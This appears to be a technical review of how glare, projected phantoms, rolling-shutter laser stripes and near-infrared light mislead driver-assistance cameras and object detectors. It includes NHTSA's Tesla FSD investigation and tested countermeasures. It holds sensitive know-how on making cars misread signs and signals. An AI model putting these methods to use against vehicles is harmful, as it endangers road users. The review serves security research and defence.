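The researchers recorded video with seven driver-assistance cameras. Two came from cars that can steer and control their speed under a driver's supervision, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a model from an unnamed "manufacturer C". The other five were simpler devices sold by HP, Pelsee, AZDOME, Imagebon and Rexing. The researchers then ran four public object detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on the recordings. All four were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs.

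In the first test, the Tesla's front camera filmed a white Honda Civic with red and blue emergency lights on its roof. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Civic was a car was above 0.9. With the lights on, the scores fluctuated, and those of YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN dipped below 0.4. In one pair of images, SSD's confidence fell from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 with them on. The 0.03 is a low point, chosen to show how flare had changed the car's colours, and doesn't represent the whole recording. Scores fluctuated similarly in footage from the other cameras and a smartphone.

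Feldman and colleagues also measured the lamps' brightness with a light sensor and found that it varied at the same frequency as the detectors' confidence. This is good evidence that the lamps caused the fluctuation in confidence, since an unrelated disturbance would be unlikely to have the same frequency.

The size of the effect depended on the lights. The researchers used the AZDOME camera to film 14 flashing patterns, seven from a set of blue lamps and seven from a set of blue and red lamps. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN still detected the car in about 90% of images at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9. With the blue and red set, its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of images.

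The confidence scores were less stable in darkness. The researchers placed a smartphone five metres from a grey Ford Fiesta with emergency lights and filmed ten videos, 15 minutes apart, as daylight faded. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in the brightest conditions and 0.59 in complete darkness. With the emergency lights off, its confidence stayed high in the dark, so darkness alone doesn't explain the lower score. The brightest reading of 160,000 lux is implausible because full midday sun gives little more than 100,000 lux, but the trend doesn't depend on that figure.

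A score of 0.59 would be above a threshold of 0.5 but below the 0.8 that Jobert and colleagues required for pedestrians. Each carmaker chooses its own threshold, which determines whether the Fiesta counts as detected.

Feldman and colleagues report that none of the three common trackers they added to Faster R-CNN made up for the detections lost in the bad images. However, the results they show are confidence scores, which can stay low even while a tracker correctly follows a known car through those images. A count of how often each tracker lost the car, and for how long, would show whether the trackers compensated for the lost detections.

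The study does not establish what caused the 16 Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detectors or the crash recordings, and they did not test whether a car would brake. They acknowledge that Tesla's own software may behave differently. They also mention driver distraction as a primary cause and ask why radar, where it was fitted, did not detect the parked vehicles.

The researchers told NHTSA and the manufacturers about their findings. The agency replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". This confirms that the problem occurs on real roads, but not whether flare, the detector or a later step causes it. Tesla thanked the researchers and said that its programme for rewarding reports of software flaws didn't cover adversarial changes to the environment.

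### Removing flare and retraining detectors

Feldman and colleagues used YouTube footage of emergency vehicles to test four neural networks that remove flare from images. None of them helped object detectors much. Faster R-CNN's average confidence was 0.63 on the untouched images and between 0.44 and 0.59 after flare removal. For YOLOv3, an older version of YOLO, the average was 0.50 before and between 0.30 and 0.51 after.

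These networks make photographs look better but don't necessarily help a detector, because they replace the flare with a plausible guess at what lay behind it, and the guess may lack the edges that a detector uses. In these tests they worked on images reduced from 1,280 × 720 to 512 × 512 pixels, which may have removed detail. Most were also too slow to process 30 images per second, which allows 33 milliseconds per image. On the faster of two graphics cards, three of the methods took 40 to 103 milliseconds per image, not counting detection, and the quickest took 12.

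Feldman and colleagues built their own countermeasure, which they call Caracetamol. It first passes each image through a denoiser, a network trained to remove the flare of emergency lights. A retrained copy of the detector then examines the cleaned image, while the original detector examines the untouched one, and the system merges their results. For the retraining, the researchers used 100,000 street images and added artificial red or blue lights to about 27,500 night scenes among them. These are the results on the YouTube footage, using the better of two ways to add the lights:

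| Detector | Version | Average confidence | Scores above 0.5 | Scores above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Original | 0.50 | 51% | 24% |
| YOLOv3 | Retrained | 0.54 | 89% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | Retrained, with denoiser | 0.71 | 100% | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Original | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained | 0.80 | 91% | 62% |
| Faster R-CNN | Retrained, with denoiser | 0.81 | 95% | 61% |
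| SSD | Original | 0.49 | 47% | 23% |
| SSD | Retrained | 0.40 | 27% | 11% |
| SSD | Retrained, with denoiser | 0.56 | 56% | 21% |

For Faster R-CNN, retraining produced nearly all of the gain. YOLOv3 needed both retraining and the denoiser, and retraining alone made SSD worse. The denoiser alone didn't raise the average for any of the three detectors.

The results also depend on the threshold. At 0.5, YOLOv3 misses half the cars without the full treatment and finds them all with it. At 0.8, it finds fewer cars with the treatment than without, because the treatment pulls its scores towards the middle of the range. A carmaker would have to set a new threshold, and would need to know how often the treated detector reports cars that aren't there. Feldman and colleagues don't give that rate, and merging the results of two detectors can add false cars as well as real ones.

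The reported speed may also be too high. On the slower graphics card, the denoiser takes 5 milliseconds and YOLOv3 takes 21, which allows 38 images per second. But Caracetamol runs two detectors, and if they had to run one after the other on one chip, the total would be 47 milliseconds, or 21 images per second.

Another approach is to detect the emergency lights themselves. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) labelled 10,437 active blue lights in 3,049 images of European emergency vehicles. They trained a detector that gives extra weight to blue areas and used it with four wide-angle cameras around a car. The detector found 94.1% of the lights in their test images and detected lights up to 70 metres away in road trials.

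Such a detector lets the car use the flash as a warning and slow down for a blue light even if it can't recognise the vehicle carrying it. With a 1-second reaction and moderate braking, 70 metres is enough to stop from about 78 km/h, but not from motorway speeds. The system estimates the light's direction, but direction alone doesn't show whether the vehicle is blocking the lane or driving on the opposite carriageway. It also detects only blue lights, so detecting a recovery truck's amber lights would require further training data.

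### Low sun and the US investigation of Tesla

A low sun can stay in the camera's view for minutes. The camera sees the shaded sides of vehicles and pedestrians ahead, so they look darkest when the veiling glare is strongest. A wet road also reflects the sun into the camera, adding a second source of glare. A short-wave infrared (SWIR) camera did better than a colour camera in some glare scenes, as described above, but the only forward-facing sensors on most cars are visible-light cameras and sometimes radar.

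Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver supervises, relies on cameras alone. Tesla began moving it away from radar in mid-2021. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, with one death and one injury, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The conditions include sun glare, fog and airborne dust, and the agency doesn't break the nine crashes down by cause.

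NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras are performing badly and warns the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Other crashes may have gone unreported because of gaps in Tesla's data.

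Tesla began developing an update to its warning system in June 2024. According to the company's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare. If this means that the neural network reads the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, the capability could preserve faint differences that processing would discard, but it could not restore saturated pixels or remove the noise that veiling glare adds.

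In March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step it must take before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). It also added six more recent incidents for review.

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July 2026 (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It asks how far away Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and how photon counting works. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA also asks whether Elon Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate.

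NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to provide eight of the answers, including those on the crashes, the alerts and photon counting (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation still appears to be open. A Chinese motoring column described it as under way on 5 December (试驾备忘录, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, 2026), but the article is AI-generated and so is weak evidence. In its published documents, NHTSA raises concerns about FSD but does not conclude that it has a defect.

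### When a car can recognise that it is blinded

Deliberately dazzling a camera wipes out part or all of the image, as sun glare does. The attack removes information without adding a false object chosen by the attacker, so the car's software may be able to detect that information is missing.

Complete blinding is the easier case to detect. Most pixels are saturated, edges vanish, and the picture no longer resembles the one taken a moment earlier. Software can check for these signs without recognising any object. Physical blockage leaves some similar signs, and carmakers can improve their checks for it through updates. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*, which concerns a separate investigation, reports that Tesla reduced the number of blocked cameras its software missed in wet and snowy conditions.

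Partial blinding is harder to recognise. With the colour camera that Jobert and colleagues used, a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high covers about 26 × 22 pixels at 100 metres, or 0.04% of the 1.5-million-pixel image. A small patch of glare can hide the car completely while the rest of the image stays sharp, so a check on the whole image would find nothing wrong. The detector then reports no car, as it would on an empty road.

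The software therefore has to assess each region of the image separately and treat a glaring patch as unknown instead of empty. It can then check the patch against the tracker and the map. If a tracked vehicle vanishes in the middle of a lane, or a traffic light doesn't appear where the map puts it, glare may be hiding it. The software can also use a second camera at a different position, which may have its flare elsewhere, or radar, which isn't affected by visible light. None of these checks is certain. For example, the tracker can't flag the disappearance of a vehicle it never detected, and failure to detect a vehicle is one of the failures NHTSA describes.

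A sensitive visibility check would also trigger on many ordinary sunsets. Drivers would receive frequent warnings and might learn to ignore them, while a driverless car would keep slowing down for no reason. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of correct and false alarms from its visibility checks, and for any changes it made to reduce unnecessary braking. Those figures would show how Tesla balances missed glare against false alarms.

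Even a correct warning can come too late. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs three seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake covers 92 metres before the car begins to slow. If the car has just left a tunnel into low sun, the sun may dazzle the driver as well as the camera.

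## Projected images and rapidly flickering light

Light can make a camera record things that aren't there, such as a person on an empty road or a green lamp on a red signal. The resulting image looks complete, so software that checks for saturated or featureless regions doesn't detect the error, as it sometimes can when glare hides part of the scene.

Visible light can mislead a camera in two main ways. A projector or screen can show a picture of an object, and a rapidly flickering light can leave stripes in the camera's image that nobody at the scene can see.

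### When a picture passes for an object

An object detector learns to recognise pedestrians from photographs of real ones, so it has little training in telling a person from a picture of one. Posters cause this error by accident. A projector can put a picture almost anywhere, but it can only add light to a surface. Adding 50 lux makes a road only 0.5% brighter under an overcast sky of 10,000 lux, but six times as bright under 10 lux of street lighting. Projections are therefore mainly a problem at dusk and at night. A digital billboard emits its own light, so it can also show a false person or sign by day.

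A single image doesn't directly show how far away each point is. For example, if a camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and a child 1 metre tall stands 20 metres ahead, a suitably stretched picture lying on the road from 20 to 70 metres ahead would cover the same pixels as the child. The two would look different once the car moved. After 10 metres, the child would be twice as tall in the image, but the flat picture would be 2.3 times as tall.

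Software can measure this difference by comparing successive images. The method fails for a picture on a wall, because the picture grows just as a real person standing against the wall would. Other clues are then needed, such as bricks showing through the pictured person's face.

### The phantom studies of 2020

Researchers use the term "phantoms" for projected or displayed pictures that a car's cameras can mistake for real objects. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested phantoms on two driver-assistance systems, a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630. Both treated flat pictures as real even when they appeared only briefly, and a fake road sign within a billboard advertisement made the Tesla stop suddenly. These systems are now several years old, so the results don't describe current cars.

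A tracker that waits for several detections may still accept a phantom, because a picture shown for half a second would outlast the wait.

The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) also tests a remedy, software that examines an object's context, surface and reflected light. The software separated phantoms from real objects with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The later version adds depth as a fourth kind of evidence. Four small neural networks each examine one kind, using only the car's camera, and the software combines their results. With a true-positive rate of 0.994 and a false-positive rate of zero, it made almost no errors on the test images.

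The check would need an even lower error rate on the road, because almost all of the many pedestrians a car meets are real. If it wrongly dismissed one real pedestrian in 10,000, it could easily cause more harm than it prevented. A cautious design would therefore respond to a suspected phantom by slowing down gently and gathering more evidence, instead of deleting the object.

### Projected lane lines in 2026

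*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) describes a more recent test on a much smaller vehicle, a wheeled robot with one camera and a neural network that chose a point on the track to steer towards. The robot was built to run at 1 to 2 metres per second, roughly walking to jogging speed. In each of the ten runs, it drove normally for 5 seconds before a projector cast false lane lines in front of it for 8 seconds.

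The average deviation from normal steering was 0.274 with the projection and 0.018 without it, in the robot's steering units. Nguyen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.226 to 0.322 for the average with the projection. The interval calculated from the spread they report over ten runs is wider, about 0.185 to 0.363, but even its lower end is about ten times the average without the projection. The robot's processing time and frame rate hardly changed, so monitoring the computer's workload wouldn't reveal the false lines.

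The test shows that projected lines can change steering, but it doesn't show how far a car would leave its lane. The researchers didn't measure the robot's path, and they worked under steady artificial light with clear markings. The robot also had no second sensor to check the camera against, whereas a road car usually has more information about where its lane runs.

Nguyen and colleagues propose several defences but tested none of them. Software could look for lines with an unexpected shape, compare successive images, or check the scene against known landmarks. They also suggest comparing camera data with lidar or radar data. Depth alone would help little, because real lane lines are flat too, but lidar also measures how strongly a surface reflects its laser pulses. Paint usually reflects them more strongly than asphalt does, and a projected line does not change the asphalt's reflectance.

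### The limits of depth from one camera

A depth check is weaker if it relies on the same camera image as the object detector. Many systems use a neural network to estimate distance from a single image. The network relies on clues that stray light can alter, such as outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the ground.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines small scratches on a lens or its cover. A bright lamp shining through a scratch produced a streak in the image. On a public set of driving images, simulated streaks made vehicles appear up to 32% closer or 36% farther away, so a car 50 metres ahead could seem as close as 34 metres or as far as 68. Tests with real scratched covers also produced substantial errors.

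The researchers designed these scratches to cause the largest errors they could, so ordinary wear should usually cause smaller ones. They didn't test projected phantoms, but their results suggest that a depth check needs evidence from outside the image, or from a second camera whose lens doesn't have the same scratch.

### How flicker becomes stripes

With a rolling shutter, as noted earlier, flickering light brightens some rows more than others. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, describe this with a formula that, in words, comes to:

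row's brightness = share from steady light + share from the lamp × lamp's average output during that row's exposure

An ordinary lamp shows how this works. On a 50 Hz mains supply, many lamps brighten and dim 100 times a second, or once every 10 milliseconds. If the camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds, the pattern repeats every

10,000 microseconds / 30 microseconds per row ≈ 333 rows

An image with 1,088 rows therefore contains about three bright and three dark bands. The flicker is too fast for people to see.

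The exposure time determines how strong the bands are. Each row averages the lamp's output over its exposure, so a long exposure smooths out the flicker. For a lamp whose output rises and falls as a sine wave, the share of the flicker that remains is

share remaining = |sin(π × flicker rate × exposure time)| / (π × flicker rate × exposure time)

For the 100 Hz lamp, this gives:

| Exposure time | Flicker that remains |
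|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 98% |
| 2.5 milliseconds | 90% |
| 5 milliseconds | 64% |
| 10 milliseconds | 0% |

An exposure of exactly one flicker cycle removes the bands, just as it prevents an LED signal from looking dark. Steady light weakens them. If the flickering lamp supplies only a fifth of the light on a sign, the bands are at most a fifth as strong as they would be under the lamp alone, so bright sunlight often makes them too faint to matter.

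The bands also move from one image to the next. At 30 images per second, the lamp completes three and a third cycles between images, so the bands shift by a third of a cycle, or 111 rows. The false pattern therefore covers a different part of a sign in each image.

Flicker from a mains lamp is unlikely to change how software reads a sign. A sign 75 centimetres tall and 20 metres away spans about 150 rows of pixels in a camera with a 12-millimetre lens and 3-micrometre pixels. The camera reads those rows in 4.5 milliseconds, less than half the lamp's cycle, so the sign shows gradual shading instead of several stripes. The experiments below used lights that researchers controlled.

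### Stripes that hide objects

Sayles and colleagues showed that stripes could change what a neural network recognised. Under their flickering LED lamps, a network classified a coffee mug as perfume up to 84% of the time. The researchers largely controlled the lighting, so the test conditions were very different from those on a road.

In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) studied a laser aimed at the camera, with no control over the rest of the scene. The laser produced stripes in all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried. To measure the effect on object detectors, they recorded stripe patterns and overlaid them on about 7 million video images, including street scenes. An object counted as hidden if no box the detector drew in the striped image matched the object's box in the original image closely enough.

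The study reports that at most 75% of objects were hidden, but its detailed results show up to 90% for the SSD detector and up to 65% for Faster R-CNN. These figures come from simulation, and the pasted patterns leave out some of a real camera's reactions, such as a change in exposure when the extra light arrives.

The stripes fell at random heights in the image, because the researchers assumed nobody outside the car could know when the camera starts each row. Random stripes can still break up the outlines a detector uses, but producing a particular false reading is harder because specific colours have to fall on specific rows.

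### Stripes on traffic signs

In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to mislead a camera system with flickering light on a road sign. They drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h, in daylight under a partly cloudy sky. The camera was a model recommended for Apollo, the open-source driving system, but the sign classifier was their own small network, which recognised all the signs correctly without interference.

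They compared several versions of the system to find out what made it work. These are the average shares of images with an error:

| Version | Any wrong sign | Most frequent or intended wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Designed stripes, timing not controlled | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| Flicker matched to the camera's image rate, car tracked | 81.5% | About 50% |
| Start of each image also known, car tracked | At least 89.5% | 83.2% |
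| Start of each image known, car not tracked | 48.2% | 35.3% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the system tracked the car. Without tracking, the share of images with the intended error fell from 83.2% to 35.3%. As a car approaches, the sign grows and moves in the image, which changes when the camera reads it and for how long, so the light has to adjust to both changes.

Timing is another obstacle. To detect when each image began, the researchers attached a sensor to the victim car's camera wiring, which requires physical access to the car. Without the sensor, they could often cause some error but couldn't choose which. Their best runs reached 94% without the sensor and 97% with it, but these figures come from single drives and are not averages.

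The effect was weaker when the sign was far away or the surrounding light was strong, and a triangular yield sign was harder to change than a stop sign. Speeds of 10, 20 and 30 km/h made no clear difference, but the researchers didn't test higher speeds. They needed details of the camera and access to the classifier, and could affect only one car at a time.

### Laser light and the colour of a signal

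A traffic signal is a simpler target in one respect, because a single coloured stripe may be enough. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rolling Colors*, aimed lasers at cameras so that a red or green stripe covered the signal in the image. They tested five cameras with two recognition programs, first with everything stationary and then with a moving car:

| Test | Red read as green | Green read as red |
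|---|---|---|
| Stationary, average of five cameras | 20.5% | 45.0% |
| Stationary, most affected camera | 30% | 86.25% |
| Moving car, laser at the roadside | 42.1% | 18% |

The often-quoted rates of 30% and 86.25% are thus averages for the worst of the five cameras. In the roadside tests, each trial was a whole drive, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the stationary ones. Misreading red as green was the more common error on the road, the reverse of the stationary result, but with so few drives (38 for red and 50 for green), chance could have affected this.

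Part of the difficulty is aiming the laser. When the researchers put it inside the car, so that it always pointed at the camera, they changed the signal's apparent colour in 23 of 27 drives. From the roadside, they did so in only 25 of 88 drives, at speeds of up to 20 km/h. They blame unsteady manual aiming, but they also report that the light reached the camera continuously in 77 of the 88 roadside drives, so the stripe's position and brightness probably mattered as well.

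Position matters because, by a simple estimate, a stripe 100 rows tall that lands at random in an image of 1,088 rows will completely cover a signal 51 rows tall in only about one image in 22. A taller stripe would cover the signal more often, but Yan and colleagues found that it also makes the detector more likely to lose the signal. In the stationary tests, the software lost it in 35% of the red-signal trials and 27% of the green-signal trials. Losing the signal is a safer failure if a map shows that one should be there, because the car can slow down.

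### Light inside the signal housing

Aiming light at the traffic signal avoids both the tracking and the timing problem, since the signal doesn't move and its glow lasts while the camera reads every row of the image. Older signals have a filament bulb with a mirror behind it and a coloured lens in front. Outside light, including light from a low sun, can reflect off the mirror and make an unlit lamp appear lit.

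In 2024, Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues, in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, tested the effect with visible and near-infrared lasers. They used a real filament signal and three recognition programs: Apollo, Autoware (another open-source driving system) and a network trained on LISA, a collection of US street images. With the signal switched on and the camera stationary indoors, they found these errors:

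| Program | Red read as green, visible laser | Red read as green, infrared laser | Green read as red, visible laser | Green read as red, infrared laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autoware | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| LISA network | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Green signals were misread as red more readily than red signals as green, as in the stationary tests by Yan and colleagues. All three programs also read a switched-off signal as red or green when a visible laser lit the matching lens. Infrared passed through lenses of every colour, but it affects only cameras that record near-infrared.

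In a further test, the camera moved towards the signal at 2.6 km/h, which is slower than walking pace. The success rate was 100% for green to red and 86% for red to green, but at that speed the test gives little indication of how long the error would last in traffic. The results also apply only to filament signals, because LED signals generally lack the large mirror that spreads the light.

The laser doesn't switch off the real lamp, so red and green appear lit together, which most signals never show. The three programs give a single answer for the whole signal, but software that examined each lamp separately could treat this combination as unknown. This check wouldn't help with a switched-off signal, because only the false lamp appears lit. An infrared-cut filter should block an infrared laser in either case.

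### Preventing or detecting stripes

Several remedies address the row-by-row readout or its results. The evidence for them varies:

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Global shutter | Tested on one camera |
| Rows exposed in random order | Simulated |
| Random starting row in each image | Proposed |
| Longer exposure | Tested in the laboratory |
| Software that recognises stripes | Tested on images with added stripes |

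Köhler and colleagues couldn't produce stripes in the one global-shutter camera they tried. This is expected, because all its rows collect light at the same time. The extra light still enters the lens and can tint or wash out the whole image. A global shutter also doesn't protect against projected images or light inside a signal housing.

Yan and colleagues simulated a shutter that exposes rows in random order. This scatters the stripe, so one that affects 100 of 1,088 rows would reach only about five of the 51 rows a signal occupies. However, neighbouring rows could be exposed up to 33 milliseconds apart. A car crossing at 15 metres per second moves half a metre in that time, so its edges would look ragged. Starting each image at a random row instead would largely avoid this problem. The stripe would stay whole but change position between images, making the error less consistent.

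A longer exposure blends neighbouring rows. In a scale-model test by Guo and colleagues, an exposure of 4 milliseconds prevented the intended misreading at every distance. At that setting, each row's exposure overlaps with those of the next 133 rows, which span almost the full height of a sign at 20 metres. But they note that driving cameras usually need exposures under 2 milliseconds to avoid motion blur. Sensors that keep a less sensitive element open for longer, to record flickering LED lamps, might also smooth out stripes, but none of these studies tested that.

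Software can instead look for the stripes. Checks that measure how much an image has changed since the last one detect blinding well but stripes poorly. In one unfavourable case, such a check detected every blinded image but only 6.55% of the striped ones. Köhler and colleagues therefore added a small network to the first layer of an object detector and trained the network to recognise stripes. It was between 98.8% and 99.6% accurate and added almost no computing time.

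The test had 3,560 images, about two minutes of video at 30 images per second. One version gave no false alarms, but the others gave 9 to 11, so the warnings would need a much longer trial before a car braked in response to them. The training and test patterns also came from the same camera, and a different camera model might produce stripes that the network doesn't recognise.

### Comparing images, maps and radio messages

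A car can also tolerate some false readings if it doesn't act on a single image. Suppose it takes a majority vote over 45 images captured in 1.5 seconds. If interference changes each image independently with a probability of 30%, the wrong colour wins less than 1% of the time, but if it changes 83% of images, the wrong colour almost always wins. Voting therefore filters out scattered errors, but not the steady ones that Guo and colleagues produced with tracking and timing.

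Voting also delays the response to a real change. A majority over 1.5 seconds takes at least 0.75 seconds to form, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 metres in that time. A designer could make the system accept red quickly and require more evidence for green. That would make it harder to send a car through a red light, but would also cause more unnecessary braking.

Pavlitska and colleagues tested a combination of such checks in their research car, using printed patterns below the signals instead of light. Their ATLAS software, which combines several images with a map, discarded invented signals and treated missing ones as unknown. Where two signals governed the same lane, changing one wasn't enough to mislead the software, because it used the unaffected one. At junctions with a single signal, the pattern sometimes still made the software read red as green under an overcast sky, but not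 under a bright one.

Guo and colleagues propose similar checks for signs but didn't test them. A second camera with a different lens and row timing would record different stripes, so the two readings should disagree, but this helps only if the software compares them. In Apollo's traffic-light system, the wide camera backs up the telephoto one, so the system could still accept a false reading from the telephoto camera. A map can store the meaning of a permanent stop sign and contradict a false reading, but it needs regular updates and may not cover rural roads.

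A car could independently check a traffic signal's current colour using a radio message from the junction. Light on a lens can't alter that message, although the car must still verify who sent it. None of these studies tested radio as a defence against false light. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS* argues that such communication would reduce the opportunities for phantoms but not eliminate them. A real pedestrian usually broadcasts nothing, so the lack of a message doesn't prove that a figure on the road is a projection.

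## Near-infrared light that drivers cannot see

If a car brakes for an image of a person projected onto the road, the driver can see the image and take over. Near-infrared (NIR) light weakens this safeguard because drivers cannot see it, but a colour camera without an infrared-cut filter records it, sometimes as a bright red or purple patch.

### How infrared becomes purple

A sensor's red, green and blue filters all let some near-infrared through. Suppose an infrared lamp adds 40 units to the reading of every red, green and blue pixel. Green pixels collect more daylight than red or blue ones, so cameras usually multiply the red and blue readings to make white objects look white. With multipliers of 2 for red, 1 for green and 1.6 for blue, the infrared becomes 80 units of red, 40 of green and 64 of blue, which is a purplish pink.

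The colour of infrared in an image depends on the camera and the scene. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) found that infrared on a road sign appeared orange in images from one automotive camera when the surroundings were bright and purple when they were dim. Very strong infrared saturates all three colour channels, leaving a white patch with a coloured rim.

Human vision fades gradually beyond red. Wang, Yao and colleagues surveyed 200 adults for *I Can See the Light* (2021) and found that seven could see light beyond 0.78 micrometres and none beyond 0.9. The result must depend on the lamp's brightness, since a strong lamp at 0.85 micrometres can show a dull red glow.

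Drivers can't see near-infrared light, but they may notice the errors it causes. If a car fails to slow for a stop sign, an attentive driver can see the sign and brake. But a driver who needs three seconds to react at 50 km/h travels 42 metres before braking, which may be too far. If the car brakes for a red light that the driver can't see, the driver will probably blame the software. A driverless car has no driver to notice either error, though anyone who later watches its recordings could notice the purple light.

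### False signals and positions in 2021

Wang and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3, mostly at night. They put infrared lamps inside a model traffic light, and the car's screen showed a red signal. With a brighter lamp, the screen also showed a line where the car should stop. The car recognized the model as a traffic light even though it was much smaller than a real one, but identified it as an obstacle when it stood too low.

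The effect reached only about 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.7 seconds, so it would barely begin to brake before passing the signal. The researchers tested what the car displayed, not how it behaved in traffic.

Wang and colleagues then directed infrared light at the car's three forward cameras, dazzling two of them and shining a group of lamps at the third. One vehicle was ahead, but the screen showed a car, a lorry and a pedestrian. The researchers suggest that the software took the lamps for a vehicle's rear lights. The car gave no warning, apparently because one forward camera still worked. It did warn the driver when the researchers dazzled all three forward cameras, or one side camera.

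Their last test was of the car's estimate of its own position. In an indoor car park without satellite navigation, a vehicle can locate itself by picking out distinctive points in each image, finding them again in later images and calculating how the camera must have moved. The researchers installed dozens of identical blinking infrared lamps in a car park and drove a research car through it at 6 to 8 km/h. The software matched one lamp with another, so it calculated movements that had not happened. The estimated path broke into pieces and at one point rose into the air.

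The car needed six human interventions in about 430 metres. Comparing the camera's estimates with wheel-speed or lidar data could have exposed some of these errors, since a car can't leave the ground. Outdoors, satellite navigation could also limit them. The test shows a weakness in locating a car by camera, but its severity depends on how much the car relies on its other sensors.

### Infrared reflected from signs

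Aiming light at a moving car's camera is difficult, as the laser tests in the previous section showed. Sato and colleagues instead shone an infrared laser at a road sign, so that the reflection reached every camera approaching the sign. They used four cameras, two of them automotive, and removed the infrared-cut filter from one of those two.

They also tested two designs of recognition software. One uses a single object detector to find and name a sign. The other uses a detector to find the sign and cut it out of the image, then a separate classifier to name it, which works better when there are hundreds of kinds of sign. They counted a trial as successful if the software missed the sign or read it as any other sign.

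Indoors, with one automotive camera 3 metres from the sign, the success rate was 100% for every model. With the other three cameras, which were tested on the classifiers, it was also 100% except in one combination, where it was 90%. A randomly placed spot of infrared affected the stop sign in 0 to 20% of trials and the speed-limit sign in 10 to 100%. That 100% rate came from a detector with a mean average precision of only 0.18 on ordinary images, so the detector's weakness may partly explain it.

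Outdoors, a car carrying the camera approached each sign from 12 metres away. The table shows the share of images with an error, as a range across two classifiers:

| Conditions | Stop sign | Speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Night, 5 km/h | 99 to 100% | 99 to 100% |
| Night, 13 km/h | 85 to 100% | 99 to 100% |
| Day, 5 km/h | 85 to 98% | 100% |
| Day, 13 km/h | 80 to 91% | 100% |

The lowest rate the researchers report, 80.5%, came at the highest speed they could safely drive. Their daytime tests were also done in dim light, about 980 lux, which is roughly a tenth of the light under an ordinary overcast sky. They expect the method to fail in strong sunshine unless the laser is powerful enough to be dangerous.

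The errors also depended on the software and the distance. A pattern the researchers designed for one general-purpose detector at 6 metres hid the stop sign in every trial at that distance, but in none at 4, 5 or 7 metres. Patterns for the stop sign often failed on a different classifier, while those for the speed-limit sign always worked. The researchers attribute this to the infrared patch standing out more on the white speed-limit sign than on the red stop sign.

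### Choosing the wrong sign

A random misreading may do little harm, but a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit could drive into a junction without stopping. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tried to cause specific misreadings by projecting computed infrared patterns onto signs with a lamp instead of a laser. They presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2026.

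They tested ten patterns for each kind of error with a stationary camera, then drove past the signs:

| Intended error | Indoors | Outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Speed limit read as a higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Any wrong sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
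| Sign missed | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The stationary rates are percentages of patterns, so 90% means nine out of ten patterns, while the moving rates are percentages of images. Each row used its own patterns, which helps explain how "any wrong sign" could have a lower rate than some specific errors.

The errors were also consistent. In one drive, the software gave the intended wrong reading in 162 of 163 images, so a majority vote over successive images would have confirmed the wrong sign.

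Daylight was the main limit. The stationary tests took place at about 1,000 lux. In simulations with a fixed lamp and European signs, stop signs were misread as speed limits 76% of the time at 10 lux, 57% at 3,000 lux and 1% at 5,000 lux, because infrared from the lamp makes up a smaller share of the light reaching each pixel as daylight increases. Headlamps made no significant difference, since European rules allow dipped beams to put only about 22 lux on a sign 9 metres away and 2 metres high.

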